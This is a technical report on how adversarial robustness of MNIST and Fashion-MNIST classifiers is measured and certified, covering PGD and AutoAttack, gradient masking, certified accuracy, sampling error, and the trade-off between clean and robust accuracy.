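In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used a lighter version of the PGD test on Fashion-MNIST, with 20 steps of ε/4 and three random starts per image. Twenty such steps can move a pixel by 5ε, enough to cross its allowed range twice. By contrast, seven steps of 0.01 from the original image can move a pixel by only 0.07, less than a quarter of the distance allowed when ε = 0.3.

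### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that at least one allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify the image. If an attack fails, another might still find such a perturbation. Further attacks can therefore only lower the measured robust accuracy, which is an upper bound on the share of these test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

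Results from different attacks must be combined image by image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 10 out of 100, and another fools it on images 6 to 15. Accuracy is 90% under each attack alone, but the classifier is correct under both attacks on only 85 images.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that developers would have no settings to tune. It has four parts:

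- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that raises cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and returns to the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, once for each of nine rival classes.
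- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
- **Square Attack** changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, avoids a weakness of cross-entropy. If the probability on the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is exactly zero and PGD cannot move. For a correctly classified image whose three highest scores are z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃, the untargeted form of the new loss is

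DLR = −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃)

With scores of 10, 6 and 2, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the prediction or the loss, but it reduces the runner-up's probability from about 2% to a number that rounds to zero.

Croce and Hein tested nine published MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. The table shows the accuracy of three of them.

| Attack | Network trained for certification | Network of Mądry and colleagues | Network of Atzmon and colleagues |
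|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 95.32% | 90.57% | 99.10% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 94.88% | 90.57% | 94.16% |
| Targeted FAB | 96.84% | 93.69% | 95.26% |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 88.56% | 90.86% |
| All four | 93.96% | 88.50% | 90.85% |

Evaluating with APGD-CE alone would have ranked the third network first by a wide margin. The robust accuracy of a fourth network fell from a published 64.25% to zero. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all eight networks that kept any robustness, so a longer gradient-free run is worthwhile on MNIST.

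Square Attack alone is not enough either. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes a face-recognition network that kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack at ε = 0.031 but 0% under the full suite. Fifty-step PGD can also overestimate robust accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a CIFAR-10 network scored 51.31% under that attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

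Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Testing a network that adds random noise or alters its input before classifying it requires an attack adapted to that step.

### How an untuned attack inflates the figure

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) measures how much robust accuracy results depend on an attack's settings. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget.

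They attacked nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with combinations of two losses, two optimisers and four step-size schedules. At 8/255, the strongest combination left an average robust accuracy of 64%, the same as AutoAttack, and the weakest left 96%. The loss accounted for most of this difference. Average robust accuracy was 64% to 68% with a loss based on the gap between class scores, and 83% to 96% with cross-entropy. With the same optimiser and schedule, changing only the loss moved the average from 64% to 96%.

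These figures come from 100 images, so a single network's result has a standard error of about five points, which is far too small to explain a gap of 32 points. The gap may differ in size on MNIST, but the remedy is still to try at least two losses and several step sizes, and to keep every successful attack.

### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give an attacker little useful guidance even though harmful perturbations exist. The main warning signs are:

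- Many entries of the input gradient are exactly zero.
- Dividing all class scores by a constant changes the measured robust accuracy, although it changes no prediction.
- PGD works best with an extreme step size, such as 2ε.
- A gradient-free attack beats PGD by a wide margin.
- Accuracy stays high at ε = 0.5.

Croce and Hein found the first two signs in a CIFAR-10 network. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and APGD-CE lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full suite lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

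A small lead for the gradient-free attack is weaker evidence of gradient masking on MNIST, where Square Attack also did best against networks with no other sign of masking. The test at ε = 0.5 is more decisive, since an attacker can then turn every image into the same mid-grey square, and the network must give them all the same label. True robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of the largest class, which is 11.35% on MNIST and 10% on Fashion-MNIST, and an attack that leaves a higher accuracy is failing.

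These checks are needed even when an attack progresses smoothly. Durgule recorded the loss and the agreement between successive gradients at every PGD step, and found similar patterns in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

### Norms and budgets

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. In *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020) explain that clothes are harder to classify, so a smaller perturbation is enough to fool the network. Other budgets are also common. Some papers on nested optimisation test with PGD-7 at 0.05, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses 6/255, or about 0.024, on Fashion-MNIST.

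Every perturbation within a budget of 0.05 is also within 0.3, so a network's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. How fast it falls depends on the network, so a score of 95% at 0.05 does not reliably predict the score at 0.3 and cannot be ranked against another network's 90% at 0.3. Reporting robust accuracy at several budgets helps. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports it at four, from 1/255 to 8/255.

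The norm matters just as much, because a Euclidean (ℓ2) budget of 0.3 is much tighter than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.3, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows an attacker to turn one black pixel white, or to change all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each.

Preprocessing can also change the scale of ε without anyone noticing. Many programs subtract the mean from MNIST pixels and divide by their standard deviation, about 0.308. An attack with ε = 0.3 on those rescaled values moves the original pixels by only about 0.09.

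### Thresholding on MNIST

Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 removes most of the attack, even at a budget of 0.3. The attack can raise a pixel of 0.1 only to 0.4, which still rounds to 0. It can push only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold.

A network can learn something similar. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). The combination max(0, x − 0.3) − max(0, x − 0.7) is 0 when a pixel's value x is at most 0.3, and 0.4 when x is at least 0.7. On a purely black-and-white image, two ReLUs per pixel therefore remove any perturbation within the budget.

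Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, added two-level rounding to networks they had already trained. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so it would have defeated plain PGD. They replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients and ran 100 attack steps.

| Dataset, budget and training | Clean, without rounding | Clean, with rounding | Attacked, without rounding | Attacked, with rounding |
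|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, ordinary | 99.17% | 98.76% | 0.00% | 75.39% |
| MNIST, 0.3, adversarial | 98.40% | 98.18% | 92.72% | 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1, ordinary | 91.18% | 77.18% | 0.00% | 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1, adversarial | 86.26% | 82.68% | 71.53% | 66.52% |

On MNIST, rounding gave an ordinary network considerable robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it removed information that the network needed, and it lowered both the clean and robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network, even though the perturbation budget was smaller.

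Some of the protection on MNIST is real. Chen and colleagues listed the pixels in each image that could cross the threshold and checked every combination of rounded values. At ε = 0.1, this proved that an adversarially trained network with rounding was correct and robust on 96.43% of the test images. At 0.3, most images had too many combinations to check, and the proven share was 4.31%. The true robust accuracy at 0.3 could therefore be well below the 97% measured under attack.

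Even on MNIST, the success of rounding depends on the dataset's particular shades. In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) recoloured the digits with other pairs of greys. If both greys are above the threshold, rounding turns the whole picture white. A defence that works on MNIST should therefore be tested on images with many intermediate shades before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

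### Certified robust accuracy

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction for an image. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every neuron. For example, a neuron with inputs 0.6 and 0.3 and weights 2 and −3 has a value of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 without an attack. If ε = 0.1, the attacker can move this by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 in either direction, so the value lies between −0.2 and 0.8. After a ReLU, it lies between 0 and 0.8.

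The verifier repeats the calculation layer by layer. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

The method is loose because it bounds each neuron separately, even when neurons share inputs. Let h be the neuron's output after the ReLU, and suppose that the correct class scores h + 0.5 and its rival scores h. The correct class always scores 0.5 higher, but its interval is 0.5 to 1.3 and the rival's is 0 to 0.8. These intervals overlap, so interval bounds give no certificate.

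More precise verifiers split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are on. They can in principle reach the exact answer, but may take exponential time. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran such a verifier on a PGD-trained MNIST network that scored 93.83% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3. The verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network that is hard to attack can therefore have a certified accuracy near zero because it is hard to verify.

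The result also depends on how well the verifier suits the network. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), one verifier certified 42% for one MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and 88% for another whose training favoured that verifier. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares two verifiers on one network and 300 MNIST images at ε = 0.2. The verifiers certified 81.67% and 83.33% of the images, and 86.00% survived PGD, so between 250 and 258 images were robust.

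### The best current figures

Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy on MNIST as of 2026. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a network on a weighted sum of two losses. One trains the network to match, on attacked images, the outputs that a PGD-trained teacher gives on clean ones. The other penalises weak interval bounds, and its weight, α, is another hyperparameter to tune. On a set of small colour photographs, lowering α raised certified accuracy at first, but lowering it further made accuracy fall steeply.

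The strongest certified result for Fashion-MNIST at 0.1 appears to come from an older paper, *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021). Its network uses neurons that compute the largest difference between their inputs and weights. Changing each pixel by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε, so a prediction is certified if the correct class leads by more than 2ε.

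| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD-trained teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD-trained teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | distance-based neurons | 87.91% | 79.64% | 77.48% |

The attacked figures for MNIST are from AutoAttack. For AD-CERT, they leave uncertainty about the true robust accuracy on the test images of only 0.66 points at 0.3 and 0.02 points, or two images, at 0.1. Fashion-MNIST has a wider range, about two points, and more room for improvement.

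A variant of the distance-based network reached 95.28% accuracy under attack on MNIST at 0.3, higher than AD-CERT, but its certified accuracy was lower, at 93.09%. The attacks may differ in strength, so it is safer to rank the two by certified accuracy.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports certified accuracy of up to 95.40% for MNIST at 0.3 and 79.54% for Fashion-MNIST at 0.25. These figures probably do not belong in the table, because developers normally certify networks of this type for ℓ2 budgets. The paper also reports a certified rate of up to 83.65% for Fashion-MNIST, which also counts images that the network consistently misclassifies.

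### Sampling error and variation between training runs

Even an exact measurement on 10,000 test images only estimates accuracy on new images of the same kind. If a share p of n test images is robust, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy this is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.6 points. With 1,000 images the standard error is about 0.95 points, and with 300 it is about 1.7.

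On MNIST at 0.3, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.03 percentage points higher than the next best method's, a lead of three images. At 0.1 the lead is one image. Neither lead is evidence that AD-CERT would do better on new digits.

The standard error describes one fixed set of weights. Retraining with a different random seed gives a different network, so the first run's accuracy may be higher or lower than is typical for the method. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the spread over three seeds under AutoAttack ranged from 0.12 to 0.68 points, depending on the method and the budget.

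Using more test images does not reduce the variation between training runs. Sampling error also stays nearly the same when runs are added, because every run is tested on the same images. Suppose three runs score 89.2%, 90.0% and 90.8%. Their standard deviation is 0.8 points, more than twice the sampling error of each score. A developer should report the average, this standard deviation and the number of test images.

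## How much clean accuracy robustness costs on these datasets

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The drop is a network's clean accuracy after ordinary training minus its clean accuracy after robust training. On MNIST, published drops range from zero to about two percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, the clearest measurement is about five points, at a third of the usual MNIST budget. Researchers disagree about whether the drop comes from the images or from how networks learn. If it comes from the images, no choice of λ can remove it.

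### A problem in which accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has d + 1 features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
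- Each of the other d features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The first feature is right 95% of the time, so a classifier that uses the average is more accurate than one that uses the first feature.

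Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label changes the mean of their average to −0.03y, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so the attack cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not avoid the conflict. Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The first feature is wrong on 5% of examples, so the classifier must get at least 80% of those right by following the weak features. After the attack, an example of class +1 with a correct first feature looks like a clean example of class −1 with a wrong one. The classifier therefore labels at least 80% of such examples −1, which is an error, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. More generally, a clean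 error of e limits robust accuracy to e × p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first feature is correct, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76%.

More data would not help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. An ordinary weight penalty does not help either. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a linear support vector machine with a squared-weight penalty, and they set the penalty's strength so that the weight vector has length 1. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training of this model gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy.

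The reason is the difference between squared and absolute weights described earlier. With a weight of 1/√d on each of d features, the squared weights add up to 1, but the absolute weights add up to √d. With η = 4/√d, the average score in the correct direction is 4, and an attack with ε = 8/√d shifts it by 8. Adversarial training puts all the weight on the first feature, and clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

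### Distances between classes in real images

This conflict arises because the attacker can make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images are close enough together for that. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measured by the largest difference at any pixel. On MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.737 for training images and 0.812 for test images. They assumed a perturbation budget of 0.1, but even with a budget of 0.3, perturbing two images towards each other closes a gap of at most 0.6, so the classes are still far enough apart.

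If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, assigning each picture to the class that contains the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation budget below r. With 2r = 0.737, a digit perturbed by 0.3 is at most 0.3 from its own class and at least 0.437 from any other. Yang and colleagues prove the general version and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. They found similar separation on CIFAR-10, where the smallest distance between training images was 0.212 and the budget was 0.031.

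The rule requires knowing every possible image in each class, but a training set contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theorem and their measurements. None of the 10,000 MNIST test digits was within 0.812 of a training digit from another class, so probably fewer than 0.03% of new digits would be.

A more serious limitation is that this distance is of little use for telling which class a new digit belongs to, because two different 3s also usually differ by nearly 1 at some pixel, where one has ink and the other does not. The measurements make an unavoidable conflict between clean accuracy and robustness on MNIST unlikely, but they do not provide a usable classifier.

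### Existence and learning

The two theorems are compatible because they assume different distributions. In the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, noise makes the two classes overlap, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem requires a gap between classes. Tsipras and colleagues also allow that a perfect classifier may exist for a real dataset. Even then, networks might get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can manipulate, and lose it when adversarial training stops them from using those features.

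On CIFAR-10, the main difficulty seems to be learning a classifier that stays robust on new images. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified about 93.5% of training images correctly under ten-step PGD, but only 43.5% of test images. The network could therefore represent a classifier that was robust on nearly all the training images. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the corresponding gap between training and test accuracy was only two to three points.

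*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar diagnosis and stresses the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues describe a supporting theoretical result by Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, but a classifier with unlimited data can be both accurate and robust.

Better regularisation can also recover some of the lost clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES on SVHN. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. Both could rise only because the original network was well short of any limit the images set on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 83.51% to 85.20% but lowered its robust accuracy from 43.51% to 43.07%.

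### The early MNIST experiments

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, described earlier, lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy at ε = 0.3. The choice of test attack affected its measured robust accuracy much more, with the network scoring 93.2% under 40-step PGD with one random start and 89.3% under their strongest version of PGD.

They also varied the size of the network. The smallest had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, and they repeatedly doubled these numbers. As the network grew, the loss on attacked images fell. A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary away from a box of possible images around each digit, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the digits alone. A small network may therefore lose a lot of clean accuracy that a bigger one would keep.

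Tsipras and colleagues used a similar convolutional network and measured the loss of clean accuracy at three perturbation budgets. They also trained on batches in which half the images were unaltered. Ordinary training gave 99.31% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 29.45%, 0.05% and 0.00% at the three budgets.

| Budget | Clean, all images attacked | Robust, all attacked | Clean, half attacked | Robust, half attacked |
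|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 99.43% | 95.29% |
| 0.2 | 98.99% | 92.86% | 99.22% | 90.79% |
| 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 99.17% | 89.51% |

On MNIST, adversarial training did not measurably reduce clean accuracy at an attack budget of 0.1. At 0.3, clean accuracy fell by 1.94 points when every training image was attacked, but by only 0.14 points when half were. Tsipras and colleagues say that mixing in clean images usually lowers robust accuracy by about as much as it raises clean accuracy. In their own MNIST result at 0.3, however, it raised clean accuracy by 1.80 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.41, so most of the loss in clean accuracy at that budget was avoidable.

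The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depended on the size of the training set. With few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, probably because the perturbed digits served as extra training examples. The benefit shrank as Tsipras and colleagues added data, and ordinary training eventually did better. The experiment stops at the size of the MNIST training set, so it cannot show whether more data than that would remove the loss of accuracy.

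They also looked for weak features in a linear classifier that separates 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training with ε = 0.2 used only the strongly correlated ones. An ordinary classifier restricted to a few strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. However, the accuracies in the printed table are unreliable. It lists the adversarially trained classifier at 70.05% on clean test images and 74.65% under attack, but a worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

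*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the network of Mądry and colleagues at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, without success above 0.3. From 0.5 upwards failure is unavoidable, as explained earlier. At 0.4 the digits are probably not the cause, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, which leaves most of the strokes distinguishable.

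### TRADES: splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, treat the balance between clean and robust accuracy as something to tune. They start from an exact identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' network had a clean error of 1.2% and a boundary error of 9.5%, so about 89% of its errors under attack were on digits it classified correctly before they were perturbed.

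TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

minimise over w the average over i of [ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + β × max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ + δ)) ]

Here f gives the class probabilities, and D is the cross-entropy of the probabilities on the attacked image, with those on the clean image as the target. The first term trains the classifier to label clean images correctly, and the second trains it to give the same answer on the attacked image, whether or not that answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, but this report uses β because λ is the regularisation strength here.

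Training works like plain PGD training, except that the attack increases D instead of the loss. The attack must start from a slightly perturbed image because D has zero gradient at δ = 0.

In a two-class example, raising β can favour a constant classifier over an accurate one. Suppose the accurate classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every clean image, and an attack lowers this to 0.4. Its clean loss is 0.105 and D is 0.876. The constant classifier gives class A a probability of 0.99 for every image. If the classes are equally common, its clean loss is 2.308 and D is 0.056. With β = 1, the total loss (clean loss plus βD) is 0.98 for the accurate classifier and 2.36 for the constant one. With β = 6, the totals are 5.36 and 2.64, so the constant classifier has the lower loss. Its robust accuracy is 50%, compared with zero for the accurate classifier.

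Zhang and colleagues varied β on MNIST at ε = 0.1, testing with 40 PGD steps, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, testing with 20 PGD steps.

| β | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 99.29% | 95.45% | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

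On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.56 points and reduced clean accuracy by 0.25 points. Most of the robust accuracy gain came by β = 2. On CIFAR-10, the same change in β reduced clean accuracy by almost ten points. Clean accuracy was highest at the smallest β on both datasets, so someone who chose β by clean validation performance would probably lose most of the benefit of TRADES.

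The best β also depends on the size of the network. Yang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6 on MNIST at ε = 0.1. In the larger of two networks, clean accuracy stayed at about 99.6% and robust accuracy rose from 98.10% to 98.73%. In the smaller one, clean accuracy fell from 99.26% to 97.54% and robust accuracy from 96.60% to 93.68%. At β = 6, the penalty was too strong for the smaller network to fit even its training images well.

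On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers, using β = 6. Its clean accuracy was 99.48%, compared with 99.50% after ordinary training, so robust training need not noticeably reduce clean accuracy here, even at this budget. Its accuracy under 1,000-step PGD was 95.60%, which is probably too high, since gradient-free attacks often lower accuracy more than PGD does on this dataset.

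### Fashion-MNIST compared with MNIST

The most useful Fashion-MNIST figures come from the networks without rounding in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The table lists them with the MNIST results above. "Robust training" means plain adversarial training, except in the row for Zhang and colleagues, who used TRADES.

| Dataset and budget | Source | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, robust training | Cost in points | Robust accuracy |
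|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Tsipras and colleagues | 99.31% | 99.36% | −0.05 | 95.05% (PGD) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Yang and colleagues, larger network | 99.51% | 99.48% | 0.03 | 98.03% (10 steps) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues | 99.2% | 98.8% | 0.4 | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Tsipras and colleagues | 99.31% | 97.37% | 1.94 | 89.92% (PGD) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Chen and colleagues | 99.17% | 98.40% | 0.77 | 92.72% (100 steps) |
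| MNIST, 0.3 | Zhang and colleagues | 99.50% | 99.48% | 0.02 | 95.60% (1,000 steps) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Chen and colleagues | 91.18% | 86.26% | 4.92 | 71.53% (100 steps) |

The papers use different networks and attacks, so their robust accuracies cannot be ranked. The drop in clean accuracy within each row is a fairer comparison, though it still depends on the network. At 99.3% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 images is about 0.08 points, so the table shows no detectable drop on MNIST at 0.1.

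In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by more than six times as many percentage points on Fashion-MNIST as on MNIST, even though the perturbation budget was smaller on Fashion-MNIST. But the clean error grew proportionally more on MNIST, where it nearly doubled from 0.83% to 1.60%, than on Fashion-MNIST, where it rose by just over half, from 8.82% to 13.74%. Part of the larger drop in accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is therefore associated with the task being harder even without adversarial training.

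Fashion-MNIST images also contain more detail that an attacker can erase. An attacker can reduce the contrast between two neighbouring pixels by up to 2ε. On MNIST, the edge of a white stroke on a black background has a contrast of 1, so at least 0.4 remains at ε = 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 is enough to erase any seam, collar or row of buttons whose contrast with the cloth is 0.2 or less. These details probably help to separate shirts, coats and pullovers with similar outlines. Like the weak features in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, they improve clean accuracy but fail under attack.

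MNIST networks can also rely on thresholding, which the rounding experiments showed works much less well on images of clothes. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training alone had produced thresholding in their robust network. The network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and each of the 3 had a single nonzero weight, so it only rescaled the image and cut off the darkest values.

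It is still unclear how much of the drop in clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues did not measure distances between its classes, and the low human accuracy suggests that some garments are ambiguous at this resolution. But the network of distance-based neurons described earlier, with 87.91% clean and 77.48% certified accuracy at 0.1, beats the adversarially trained network of Chen and colleagues on both measures. At least 1.65 points of the 4.92-point drop therefore came from the method or the network.

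### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on the trade-off mostly uses harder datasets. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but not MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They looked at training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of a tenth of the usual budget can push them across it. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness, whereas weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust.

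RAAT combines a weaker attack near the decision boundary with a second term that blends two attacked versions of an image. This term trains the network to give the blend the average of its predictions on the two clean versions, weighted in the same proportions. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, compared with PGD training. These are averages over three runs, and the attacks were strong enough to make the gains credible. But the gains are small compared with the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the other papers here exceed 92%. The weaker attack near the boundary may be worth trying on Fashion-MNIST, where many garments are likely to be close to it.

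Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) come closer to joint tuning in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*. One of their methods sums the loss on clean images, the loss on attacked images and a squared-weight penalty. They chose the penalty's coefficient, λ = 0.005, by grid search on validation data. They tested their defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a stated budget of 0.1.

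These robustness figures are not credible, because they differ too much between attacks. On MNIST, a ResNet-50 trained with the weight penalty scored 98.75% both on clean images and under PGD, but 6.56% under FGSM and 0% under a repeated version of FGSM. A working PGD attack with the same budget should have found many of the perturbations that FGSM found in a single step. One possible cause is that the formula printed for generating PGD examples in training takes a single step of 2/255, about 0.008, instead of many steps within a budget of 0.1.

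The study has other problems. A summary table gives the weight-penalty method 93.13% under PGD on CIFAR-10, but the detailed results for the same network give 87.50%. The accuracies of the defended networks are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests they were tested on about 320 images instead of 10,000. Pham and colleagues also measure robustness by the drop in accuracy under attack, which is zero for a network that gives every image the same label. Five of their six MNIST networks trained with a gradient penalty scored exactly 13.44% on both clean and attacked images, which is consistent with giving every image the same label. They suggest using these networks to detect attacks, but this would not work if the networks' output never changes.

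In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) trained networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without adversarial examples, using a regulariser that makes the network's internal representations similar for images with similar pixels. They report better resistance to random noise and to some attacks that do not use the network's own gradients, but not to SimBA, another attack of that kind. They did not test against PGD or AutoAttack, so their results cannot be added to the table above.

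## What experiments on joint tuning have found

Joint tuning is worthwhile if choosing λ while training against an attacker gives a better classifier than adversarial training with a sensible fixed λ. Published experiments use either small regression problems or small images, and in nearly all of them the method with the most levels of optimisation did best. But most of the methods it was compared with did not train against an attacker, so the results mainly measure the benefit of adversarial training.

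### Regression under random noise

Sato and colleagues compared their three-level model with a two-level model that tunes λ without an attacker. Both models are linear. The four datasets cover diabetes progression, Boston house prices, red wine quality and white wine quality. They standardised every feature and the target, then picked 40 rows at random for training and 100 for validation, leaving the rest for testing. The table gives the mean squared error on test data with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.08) added to the features.

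| Dataset | λ tuned, no attacker | λ tuned, with attacker | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.057 | 0.860 | 19% |
| Boston | 0.490 | 0.433 | 12% |
| Red wine | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.7% |
| White wine | 0.875 | 0.866 | 1.0% |

The targets have a variance of 1, so predicting the average for every row would give an error of about 1. On the noisy diabetes data, the model tuned without an attacker did slightly worse than that.

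Each of these errors is the error on unaltered data plus the extra error from the noise. For a linear model with weights w, independent noise with standard deviation σ raises the expected squared error by q = σ²‖w‖². If M is the error without noise and n is the number of test rows, the variance of the error across noise draws is (4qM + 2q²)/n. The paper reports this spread, so we can solve for q.

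On the diabetes data (302 test rows in the usual version), the noise adds about 0.48 to the two-level model's error and 0.23 to the three-level model's. Without noise, their errors would be about 0.58 and 0.63. The attacker therefore seems to have made the model more robust but slightly worse on clean data.

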